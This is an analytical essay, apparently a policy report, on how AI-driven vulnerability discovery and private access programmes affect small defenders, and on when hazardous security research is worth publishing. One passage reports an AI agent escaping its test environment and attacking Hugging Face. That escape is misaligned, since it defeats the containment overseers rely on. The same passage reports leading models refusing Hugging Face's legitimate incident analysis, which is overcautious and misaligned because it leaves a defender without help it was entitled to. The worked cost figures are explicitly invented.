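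The backlog of unpatched flaws is still growing. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532, so maintainers received six or seven reports for every flaw they fixed. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out the flaws that nobody had patched yet.

Maintainers also get reports from sources other than Anthropic. The team behind OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption, told Infosecurity Magazine that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because many people were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. The reports have also improved, which makes them harder to ignore.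 Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, as saying that worthless AI reports had vanished but very good ones were arriving faster than ever and putting a serious load on the team. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

Paid staff seem to make a large difference. Mozilla, which pays developers to work on the open-source browser Firefox, fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Many open-source projects have little money to hire anyone. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4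 million in 2024. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million.

The flaws on the dashboard came from private reports, not published papers, but they show that a maintainer is limited by how many flaws she can fix. Suppose she can fix ten a month and has fifty waiting. If a paper reveals another one, she still fixes ten. The paper helps her users only if the new flaw is more serious than the tenth most serious on her list, and the gain is the difference in seriousness between the two. Attackers who read the paper can use the new flaw whether or not she gets to it.

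Research that saves a maintainer time should therefore help her more than research that adds to her work. According to Zorz, Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. Maintainers still have to review such fixes, but reviewing a good fix is usually quicker than writing one. The invented paper would help the maintainer more if it included a method for fixing flaws as well as finding them.

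### Smaller governments

Poland's national computer-emergency team, CERT Polska, shows what a public agency outside the largest cyber powers can now do. Its *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026) describes six flaws that the team found in MikroTik's router software using two OpenAI models, which it could access through a programme for government agencies. By combining two of the flaws, an attacker could take full control of any router that accepted SSH logins from the internet, without a password.

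The team built an isolated laboratory with MikroTik machines and let an AI agent create and restore them, compare software versions and write test scripts. The team got particularly good results by having the agent treat a protocol as a series of stages and test what happened when it skipped, repeated or reordered them. People still did the most laborious parts, which were gathering background on RouterOS, designing the laboratory, choosing where to look, and confirming each finding on a real system.

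CERT Polska traced successful attacks using the two flaws back to at least 2 September 2026. eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* reports that MikroTik released its patches the next day. CERT Polska confirmed that the patches stopped the attacks it had seen. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* reports that a scan on 5 September found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with SSH open to the internet. The scan did not test for the flaws, so some of those devices may have been safe.

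ENISA has also used an OpenAI model to find four software flaws, all of which now have fixes. According to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*, the most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking software flaws. The program did not check whether someone had already used an account-recovery link, so an attacker could reuse an old link to take over the account. OpenAI also describes a joint review in which ENISA and CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, examined 27 software projects using models from several companies. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed about 84, or 95%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that figure, which covers only the possible flaws that maintainers had time to assess.

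These agencies had expert staff and private access to advanced models, which ENISA obtained only after months of requests. Their results don't show that a published paper would have had the same effect. CERT Polska's public description of how it searched could still help another agency with similar experts, especially once such models are easier to get. In July 2026, ENISA (2026) expected models that anyone can download to reach a similar level within nine to 12 months. Even then, an agency would need experts like those who did the hardest parts of the Polish work.

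No state with much less capacity seems to have published comparable results. ENISA's 2026 index rates 22 of the EU's 27 members between 60 and 80 out of 100, and three between 40 and 60. But Help Net Security explains that the index tracks national policy and practice, so a country can score well without a team that can find new flaws.

A less specialised agency can still use someone else's findings. CERT Polska published its warning on 5 September, according to Clubic. Two days later Thailand's national team, ThaiCERT, passed it on in *Attacks Detected Exploiting MikroTik Router Vulnerabilities to Gain Unauthenticated System Control* (2026), adding that home users who had kept MikroTik's default firewall settings were protected. Passing on a clear warning takes far less expertise than discovering the flaw or turning a research paper into advice that a router's owner can follow.

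### Protection through intermediaries

Most small defenders who benefit from security research probably never read it. Their software maker reads it and releases a patch, their service provider changes a setting, or a scanning tool starts to look for the flaw. Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge companies to benefit this way when large companies use AI to repair the software they sell to everyone else.

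The readers of a paper and the people it protects can therefore be entirely different groups. Suppose no small company reads the paper, but ten service providers do, and each protects 200 small clients from an expected loss of $500 apiece. They prevent $1 million of losses, about twice as much as all 99 active defenders in the example with 10,000 readers. Someone surveying the readers would conclude that small companies had gained nothing. But if the researchers could have told the same ten providers privately, publication was not needed to prevent those losses, so it also matters whether the providers are marginal readers.

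It is easy to tell some intermediaries about a flaw privately, but not others. The following judgements are rough and assume the flaw is in one piece of software.

| Intermediary | Does it need public release? |
|---|---|
| Maker of the flawed software | Seldom, because researchers usually know who it is |
| Large cloud and security companies | Seldom, because there are few of them |
| National response teams | Seldom, because most are easy to identify |
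| Makers of products that contain the flawed software | Often, because nobody may have a full list |
| Small IT service providers | Usually, because there are too many to tell in secret |
| Volunteers who write free scanning tools | Usually, because nobody knows in advance who they are |

ENISA gave governments private notice of its July paper by sharing it under embargo with the EU's network of national response teams. Makers of products that contain other people's software are harder to reach. Zorz notes that the vast majority of open-source applications don't come with a machine-readable list of their components, so a researcher may be unable to find out which products contain a flawed library.

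Protection through intermediaries can also be slow. Heartbleed, a flaw found in OpenSSL in 2014, let attackers steal sensitive information from servers. According to Murphy and Stone, users of affected web servers and browsers could update quickly, but owners of products with a built-in web server, such as industrial control systems, had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, the update never came. If a repair has to pass through three suppliers and each takes two weeks, a small company can't begin to install it for six weeks. Telling the suppliers privately first could let some of that time pass before attackers learn of the flaw.

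Keeping the flaw secret for that long is getting harder. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, told colleagues that maintainers were gradually giving up on embargoes for flaws found with widely available tools, because somebody else could publish the same flaw the next day. Similarly, CERT Polska published its warning about MikroTik flaws early because people were already reconstructing some of them from the company's patches.

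The table is too optimistic for many kinds of AI research, because a general method has no single manufacturer to warn. The largest software companies could get early warning of the invented paper, but a maintainer with 5,000 users would probably have to wait for publication.

### When a warning is enough

Sceptics can reasonably object that knowledge does little for people without staff or money. Equifax had been told about its flaw, service providers leave critical patches for months, and maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already have. Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* that finding more flaws might harm organisations without several layers of defence. However, he expected software makers to eventually use AI to remove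 flaws from their products.

Small defenders can take some protective measures cheaply and without understanding the attack. CERT Polska advised router owners to block outside access to SSH and a few other services if they couldn't install the patch immediately. Someone who knows the router can do that without buying anything. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that basic measures still work, such as giving each program and user only the access they need.

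Protections other than patching matter more when attackers strike before a patch exists, because even a company that patches instantly is exposed until then. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a Google estimate that the first attack now comes, on average, seven days before the patch. A few flaws that attackers exploited long before a patch could skew that average, so it doesn't prove that most attacks come before the patch.

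One weakness of the reply is that many small companies know about cheap measures but don't take them. Two-factor authentication had been standard advice for years, yet only 40% of British businesses had adopted it. A warning about a specific attack may still work where general advice has failed, because it gives the owner a reason to act right away. MikroTik seems to have had this in mind when it sent a phone alert about the update to customers who had its app, which it had not done before.

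But neither the alert nor the Polish advice required publishing an attack. CERT Polska told administrators which services to block and which traces to look for, and deliberately left out exploit code and details that would help someone automate the attack. Easy defensive measures are therefore a good reason to publish warnings, but a much weaker reason to publish everything. Researchers who find a new way to manipulate chatbots might warn people not to let a chatbot make payments without a person's approval.

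## Private channels and the defenders they leave out

CERT Polska could leave the attack details out of its public warning because it had already worked privately with MikroTik, which had to write the fix. If everyone who needed a finding could get it privately, publication would mainly help attackers. Their access depends on who runs the private channel and whom the operators let in.

### Who chooses the recipients

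Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes how coordinated disclosure works. The finder usually starts by reporting the flaw to the software's maker, either directly, through a bug bounty programme (which pays for valid reports), or through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center. The finder then commonly gives the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix. An authorised organisation, often the maker itself, reserves a public identification number for the flaw and usually publishes the record with the fix. If the maker doesn't respond, the finder can get a number from an independent organisation and publish without the maker's cooperation.

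Whoever finds a flaw therefore chooses who hears about it first, and the software's maker strongly influences who hears next. A company that only uses the software normally has no right to hear before the public does. In China, regulations limit both choices. Since September 2021, makers have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and the rules forbid sharing details with foreign organisations other than the maker.

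People who run these channels have a good reason to keep them small, because each added recipient might leak the secret before the fix is ready. Suppose each recipient has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The vulnerability then has a 90% chance of staying secret with 10 recipients, a 37% chance with 100, and almost no chance with 1,000. A finder who wanted to warn every small company could not do so secretly, and would have to choose a few recipients who can protect many other people.

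### Who knew about Heartbleed, Meltdown and Spectre

The finders of Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, did not always choose to tell those who could protect the most people. According to bennyboy64's *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, a Slashdot post about a Sydney Morning Herald investigation, Google found the flaw by 21 March and told OpenSSL on 1 April. Codenomicon, a Finnish security testing company, found it independently on 3 April. The public learned of it on 7 April.

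bennyboy64's *Heartbleed Sparks 'Responsible' Disclosure Debate* lists who learned of it earlier. Facebook knew, as did Akamai and CloudFlare, which deliver web pages on behalf of many other sites. Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, ran an informal warning programme for other operating-system projects on OpenSSL's behalf. It alerted SuSE, Debian, FreeBSD and AltLinux a few hours before the announcement, while Ubuntu, Gentoo and Chromium tried to get advance notice too.

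Nobody privately warned Cisco or Juniper, whose network equipment needed repairs, or Amazon Web Services, which rents computers to a large part of the internet. Twitter, Yahoo, Tumblr and GoDaddy weren't warned either. These companies were among the most capable defenders in the world, and they became marginal readers of the public announcement because they had been left out of the private warnings.

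Some critics blamed commercial rivalry. The Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* quotes Willy Susilo, a professor at the University of Wollongong, who called Google "very selfish in this particular instance" for withholding the flaw from competitors such as Yahoo. The risk of a leak is a more charitable explanation for leaving out Yahoo, but it doesn't explain as well why Google took at least 11 days to tell OpenSSL, which had to release the fix. Two teams found the flaw within about two weeks of each other, so an attacker might have found it in that time too.

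Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in computer processors, stayed secret much longer. Silicon Republic reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, told Intel and other chipmakers in June 2017 and gave them 90 days, a deadline it later extended. Amazon, which was left out in 2014, was included this time and worked on protections for Linux and for Xen, a program that lets several customers share one machine.

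According to Reuters (2018), Intel did not tell US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, about the flaws until 3 January 2018, after the news site The Register had begun to report them. Intel said it had seen no need to share the information because hackers hadn't exploited the flaws. It also argued that telling more people would have raised the risk of premature disclosure, and said it had consulted the CERT Coordination Center's guide before deciding. Intel could choose not to tell US-CERT for six months, even though national response teams are easy to identify and contact.

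A late warning does more harm to some defenders than others. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* quotes Senator John Thune and Representative Greg Walden on companies that must test patches extensively before installing them. These companies stay exposed while they test, whereas a company told in advance can finish testing before attackers learn of the flaw. The hardware site TechPowerUp describes lawmakers' complaint that thousands of American companies were unprepared on 3 January, but nobody seems to have estimated how much the delay harmed them.

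### Private access to AI models

The large AI developers share some knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats and worrying capabilities. If a researcher discovered a new way to manipulate chatbots, a warning shared through the Forum could reach the companies that run the most widely used ones. It would not by itself reach a small company that builds its product on a downloaded model. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the members share with each other.

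Most of the newer private channels give defenders access to a model instead of a finding. They can have many more members, because a customer who uses a model on its developer's computers can't leak the model itself. But a member could misuse the model, or lose control of an account to someone who will. A developer can reduce that danger by checking applicants and monitoring how members use the model.

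| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What members get | Claude Mythos Preview | General models with adjusted safeguards, or specialised security models |
| Size | 12 launch partners and over 40 others in April 2026; about 150 more in June | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September 2026 |
| Reach | More than 15 countries in the June expansion | United States, NATO, the EU's ENISA, and agencies in France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine, among others |

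The twelve launch partners are Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Amazon and Cisco got no early warning about Heartbleed in 2014, so early access has widened since then, at least among large companies. Anthropic said at the launch that over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access, but did not name them. It also pledged $4 million to groups that work on open-source security, and up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

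In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said in June that new members must meet its security requirements and that most of them provide critical infrastructure to many countries beyond their own. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* quotes Anthropic's estimate that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such members is a sensible way to distribute scarce places, because each place protects as many people as possible. It also means that a small company can get in only if many others depend on it, as they do on some open-source projects.

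Anthropic did not name the countries. Mint, citing the Financial Times, lists India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries, and names NATO and ENISA as members. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries, but none of the 14 listed is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models.

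OpenAI checks applicants for Daybreak through its Trusted Access for Cyber system. Members include security companies, defence organisations and police forces. The figure of 2,000 counts "organizations and workspaces", so there may be fewer separate organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO alone has used up to 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in a month. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* links OpenAI's statement to a NATO conference in Izmir.

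Members do not all get the same help. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports OpenAI's figures for how often its models carried out a set of requests from defenders. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them. The same model complied with 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends for most defenders, while the specialised model in the more restricted Daybreak Red complied with 95.0%. TechRadar could not check these numbers. The requests were probably unusually sensitive, because OpenAI presents Blue as suitable for finding flaws and checking patches, and it would be of little use if it refused 98% of normal work. Still, members in the wrong tier may be refused help with difficult work.

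OpenAI has tried harder than Anthropic to reach small defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) pledges $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which OpenAI wants recipients to use within six months. The programme starts in the United States and gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. A week later, OpenAI offered Daybreak Blue to every verified government body in the United States, including local and tribal ones. It waived Blue's monthly fee of $15 per user and halved the usage charge, but kept Daybreak Red at its commercial price.

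The billion dollars caps the help OpenAI is willing to supply and doesn't show how much anyone has received. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that it is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American organisation that shares security information with thousands of public bodies, but hasn't disclosed how many are taking part. Utilities from 40 states came to one of its meetings. A water company with nobody to install patches would still need someone to do so after attending, and OpenAI acknowledges that access is useful only with training and support.

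### How firms with early access fared

Mosk's study, published in November 2026, is the best evidence so far of what private access does for the firms that get it. He compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms over the year from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms serve as a comparison group because none of them could join. They had their own AI tools, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos over weaker models, not over having no AI.

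Each disclosed flaw leaves a public record, which allowed Mosk to count how many flaws each firm disclosed every month. His main equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where N is a firm's number of disclosed flaws in a month and *access* is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined, and 0 otherwise. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's much larger stock of software. The month effect removes changes that affect all the firms equally. What remains, β, is the additional growth at firms with Mythos. Mosk estimated it at 0.784, which means that their disclosures grew by a factor of about 2.2 relative to the Chinese firms. They had disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month each before the launch, and access added about 36.

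The estimate depends considerably on the comparison.

| Glasswing firms compared with | Months of access covered | Increase in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | Up to six | about 120% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | Up to six | about 120% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for an earlier Anthropic model | Up to six | about 63% |
| 26 large firms from other countries | Up to two | about 40% |

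The nine Russian firms in the sample hardly matter, because they disclosed only ten flaws between them. The third comparison is more important. Chinese firms had no access to any Anthropic model, so part of the difference could come from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February. Allowing for that roughly halves the increase. But the launch partners were already using Mythos in March, and this method attributes its effect that month to Opus 4.6, so 63% may be too low.

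The comparison with large firms elsewhere ends in May 2026, because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. The lower figure partly reflects this shorter period, since the gap with Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. The lower figure is also much less statistically certain. Access seems to have increased disclosures substantially, but "more than doubled" is probably near the upper end of the plausible estimates.

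Mosk found little sign that the increase in disclosures came from trivial flaws or from old ones that the firms had known about but not disclosed. Disclosures of the more damaging flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier number. The median time between reserving a flaw's identification number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, whereas clearing a backlog should have raised the median.

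The firms' own use of Mythos may not account for the whole increase. Flaws found by their staff rose from about four a month per firm to 32, which is strong evidence that the model helped, but this accounts for only about a third of the rise in all disclosures. Reports from outside the firms rose from about 18 a month to 54, accounting for about 42% of the rise, and the records don't show who found the rest. Some of the outside finders may have worked for other Glasswing members, but most of the increase came from people and teams with no credited flaw in 2024. They may have been using public AI tools to search for flaws in well-known products. If they did this less with Chinese products, their findings would inflate the comparison's estimate of Mythos's effect.

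### Whether repairs and attacks changed

The firms did not repair reported flaws more slowly after their disclosures surged. Mosk measured this with flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which records both when it told the maker and when a fix came out. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. He also found that Linux distributions, which package software for users and did not have Mythos, still took a median of one day to pass on the fixes, the same as before.

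Those figures include only disclosed flaws, most of which had been fixed. In its 22 May update, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. The 13 firms' additional disclosures came to roughly 470 a month. VulnCheck calculated that after five months, only 9.8% of the findings in Anthropic's ledger had reached a maintainer and 0.8% had a confirmed fix. Many of the rest may be harmless or mistaken, since people had yet to check them. But if even a modest share are real, insiders know of many unpatched flaws that the people able to fix them have not seen.

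The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details, and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Some independent tests do favour Mythos. On one that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used, it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But that test measures whether a model can write working exploits, so the result doesn't fully refute Schneier's claim about finding flaws. His complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't judge how well a private channel works without information that only its owner has.

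Mosk's results on attacks are weaker than they sound. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws no later than a month after publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change detectably relative to the 26 large firms from other countries.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number they exploit stays the same. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. At 29 disclosures per firm, the 13 firms disclosed about 377 flaws a month, of which 6.5 is 1.7%. If disclosures rise by two thirds to 628 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.0% although nobody has prevented an attack. Mosk attributes the fall to this dilution and calls it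 suggestive.

The unchanged number is partly good news. Disclosure has often armed attackers in the past, but there is no sign that publishing these hundreds of additional flaws did so. Other people published exploit code for the additional flaws about as often as for earlier ones, but attackers' use of such code did not rise in proportion. This fits the idea that attackers have limited time and choose the most rewarding flaws. However, the numbers are too small to be sure. They rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms' products, but not a moderate rise or fall.

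Mosk's data also end too early to show the main benefit that Glasswing is meant to have. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the secret exploits they used between April and September. If Mythos is now finding flaws that attackers would have found in 2027, the number of attacks should fall later.

### The researchers who moved elsewhere

Independent researchers who look for software flaws did not get access to Mythos, and those who had specialised in Glasswing firms' software had to compete with it. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had been active in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than expected, based on similar researchers without that exposure, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Researchers were no less likely to be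 active after the launch.

This could indirectly benefit the defenders whom Glasswing left out, because skilled people moved from well-protected software to software that needed them more. But the effect is small. The 981 researchers who had mainly studied Glasswing code previously found an average of 0.02 flaws a month each in other non-Chinese firms' code. At two and a half times that rate, or 0.05, they would together find about 29 more a month. That would add roughly half a per cent to the average of about 5,200 flaws a month that the world's software makers and researchers disclosed over the period Mosk studied.

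Part of the shift may also have begun before the launch. Researchers chosen for their work on a certain kind of software in 2024 will tend to drift away from it, and Mosk's monthly figures show some drift during 2025. The established researchers found less in Glasswing code, but newcomers more than made up for the decline. Outside reports on that code roughly tripled, so it did not lose the attention of outsiders.

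### Hugging Face without a channel

While the Glasswing firms were using Mythos, Hugging Face, a large AI company without comparable access, had to investigate a break-in. An agent built with OpenAI's technology had escaped its test environment and attacked the company in July 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, leading American models declined to analyse the attack data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download.

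Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue concluded that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones". Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, argued that restrictions disadvantage legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models elsewhere. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the bank Robert W. Baird, instead wanted American companies to control who gets which abilities, rather than refuse everyone or remove the safeguards.

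OpenAI did roughly what Kothari recommended, and by 21 July it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. This shows that a developer can admit a defender quickly, but Hugging Face was famous and OpenAI's own agent had caused the damage. A small hospital's only IT employee, locked out of the same models, could hardly expect to be admitted within days.

The case also shows that an outsider may have an adequate substitute. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on the test where Mythos scored 57.2, so it is much weaker at developing exploits, but Hugging Face only needed to make sense of records. When an open model can do defenders' work, restricting the best models hurts them less, but it also restrains attackers less because they can download the same open model.

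Defenders cannot rely on a private channel that they have to join during an emergency. A company should apply beforehand, and a developer that wants to protect more than its existing customers should make it easy to do so. Hugging Face was a capable defender with a legitimate purpose. If it had no access when it needed it, thousands of less prominent companies are probably in the same position without knowing it.

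### Why access to a model differs from access to a finding

Neither Mosk's study nor the Hugging Face case directly tests the effect of publishing or withholding a paper. A model does work for its user, whereas a published finding gives readers information. Hugging Face already had the records of its own break-in but needed help reading them, which no paper on AI attacks would have provided. Mosk's firms gained a faster way to search their own code, and they might already have read every published paper on the subject.

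Withholding a finding also affects outsiders differently from withholding a model. The Glasswing firms keep Mythos to themselves but publish the flaws they find with it, and their customers get the fixes. If the university group in the invented example shared its method only with large software companies, those companies could also repair and disclose the flaws it revealed. But a maintainer who had never heard of the method could not look for similar flaws in her own library, and no outsider could check whether the method worked or improve on it.

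A developer can also monitor how members use a model and then move them between tiers or close their accounts, while a researcher can't take back a published paper from one reader. This makes managed access less risky than publication for anything a developer can run on its own computers, including the invented paper's model. The group could let approved defenders submit software for analysis without giving them the weights.

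Access to the idea behind the model would be much harder to manage. Once the group explains to 2,000 organisations that an AI model can reconstruct flaws from updates, somebody will mention it at a conference. A university group also lacks the staff to check 2,000 applicants. OpenAI and Anthropic can check that many because they are large companies with existing accounts, identity checks and a commercial reason to recruit customers. The success of their programmes is therefore weak evidence that ordinary researchers could replace publication with a private list.

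### How many capable defenders have a channel

The claim that capable defenders already have private channels is mostly true of a company whose own product contains the flaw. Coordinated disclosure begins with a report to that company, and Google told Intel about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in its processors six months before the public knew. The claim is much less reliable for defenders who only use or build on the product. Amazon Web Services had no advance notice of Heartbleed, the US government's emergency team had none of Meltdown and Spectre, and American models refused Hugging Face's requests.

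The defenders left out of private channels may be few, but one of them could be a cloud company that protects thousands of customers. That protection counts as a benefit of publication only if nobody had told the company privately. Adding one company to the list of those told privately can therefore reverse the estimated effect of publishing, and Google, Red Hat and Intel seem to have chosen whom to tell largely at their own discretion.

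Private access to tools grew substantially in 2026. Glasswing went from about 50 organisations to about 200, and Daybreak reached as many as 2,000. The argument that leading defenders can get the best AI models privately is therefore much stronger than it was a year earlier. There is no similar evidence for private access to research findings. The closest thing to a private channel for findings is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are a few AI developers. If a new attack method affected many kinds of software, most capable defenders would probably still learn of it from the paper.

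### How far insiders' repairs reach

Outsiders don't need to know about a flaw if an insider repairs it for them. The protection is most complete when the insider runs the service. Once Facebook had repaired its servers against Heartbleed, its users were safe from attacks on those servers without doing anything. When an insider sells software that customers run themselves, the customers must install the fix, and this is where many small defenders' problems begin. Mosk's results on repair times are good, but his data don't show whether or when customers installed the fixes.

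The insiders also make only a small part of the software that attackers exploit. Mosk's records include 1,624 flaws that were disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026 and that attackers are known to have exploited. Of these, 221, or about 14%, were in the products of the 13 original Glasswing firms, so even perfect repairs to those products would have left most of the exploited flaws in place. The count understates the firms' importance, because a flaw in Windows can expose far more people than one in an obscure website plug-in. Glasswing members also search open-source code, and the 150 organisations that joined in June make software too.

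Some outsiders can lose protection because of where their equipment comes from. Many of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, including TOTOLINK and Tenda routers, which criminals assemble into large networks of infected devices. Those companies cannot use Mythos, so they must look for flaws with weaker tools. This can leave a shop in Spain with one of their routers less protected, even though Glasswing reportedly covers Spain. Criminals can use the infected devices to attack anyone, so the gap also affects people who have never bought Chinese equipment.

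Security companies can pass on the benefits of private access to customers who would never qualify for it themselves. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare will use Daybreak's models to protect their clients. By September, partners had announced more than 35 products and services based on the models. This is probably the most promising way to reach small companies, because a company that already pays Sophos or Cloudflare gets better protection without hiring anyone. It doesn't help companies that can't afford such a service, and nobody has published figures on how many break-ins it has prevented.

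More patches also mean more work for whoever has to install them. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular advises businesses to spend five minutes on Anthropic's announcement and then return to their own patching. He expects software makers to issue warnings faster than most companies are prepared to handle them. Companies that install patches automatically benefit from each one, but those that install them months late or never will be using software with some of the roughly 470 additional flaws a month, which attackers can now look up.

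## How different estimates lead to opposite publication advice

A private channel is only one way to release a hazardous result. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the decision into what a group releases, when, and to whom. The university group with the invented paper about software updates could make each of these choices separately.

| Choice | Options for the invented paper |
|---|---|
| Content | The idea alone; the detailed method; the code; the model's weights; a finished tool that anyone can run |
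| Audience | Software makers; approved applicants; other researchers; everyone |
| Timing | Immediately; after an agreed delay; in stages; never |

The group can also mix them. For example, it could publish the idea today, give the code to approved applicants in three months and never release the weights. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that AI researchers already make such choices, often for practical or commercial reasons. Few always publish a working system, and many leave out the data, code or models that someone would need to repeat the work easily. A group that leaves out its code for safety reasons is therefore doing something fairly ordinary.

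Shevlane and Dafoe suggest another option: favouring defenders by putting extra work into protective tools and publishing those. For the invented paper, that could mean releasing a program that hides what an update repairs while withholding the model that reveals it.

### From an estimate to advice

The best choice depends on who the marginal readers are and on what each side still needs.

| Estimate of the marginal readers | Advice | What would change it |
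|---|---|---|
| Mostly defenders who can act on the paper immediately | Full publication | Attackers turn out to act much faster |
| Mostly defenders, but they must wait for a few software makers to write a fix | Delay, with early warning to those makers | The makers ignore the warning, or attackers are already using the flaw |
| Defenders who need only the idea, and attackers who need working code | Publication without working parts | AI agents can rebuild the code from the description |
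| Attackers and defenders who both need the working parts, where the defenders can prove who they are | Managed access | Most of the defenders can't apply, or don't |
| Mostly attackers, because defenders already know or have no defence to build | Withholding | Somebody finds a workable defence, or the attackers turn out to have the result already |

Small changes in an estimate can move a paper from one row to another. In the example with 10,000 readers, full publication prevented $495,000 of losses and caused $600,000. Suppose each kind of restricted release keeps only part of the benefit and part of the harm. The shares in the next table are invented, like the rest of the example. The last three columns differ only in the share of attackers who are marginal, which was 60% in the original version.

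| Release | Benefit kept | Harm kept | Net effect at 60% | At 30% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 100% | 100% | −$105,000 | $195,000 | $395,000 |
| Delay | 90% | 60% | $85,500 | $265,500 | $385,500 |
| No working parts | 50% | 30% | $67,500 | $157,500 | $217,500 |
| Managed access | 40% | 5% | $168,000 | $183,000 | $193,000 |
| Withholding | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Managed access is best if 60% of the attackers are marginal, delay is best at 30%, and full publication is best at 10%. Three advisers who agree on how many people will read the paper, how many will act and how much damage each will do could still give different recommendations if they disagree about this percentage.

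Someone who thinks full publication would do harm need not recommend secrecy. At 60%, each of the restricted releases does better than withholding. With these shares, withholding is best only if full publication would cause more than $3.96 million of harm, over six times the original figure. But the table leaves out the cost of checking applicants. If the university group couldn't afford that, a delay would be its best choice at 60%.

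### GPT-2 and Grover

OpenAI called the staged release of its text generator GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It published a paper and a small version of the model in February 2019, and released larger versions over the following months. In a 2019 report on the release, OpenAI sorted possible misusers into three tiers, from lowest to highest: people with little skill and few resources, people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers.

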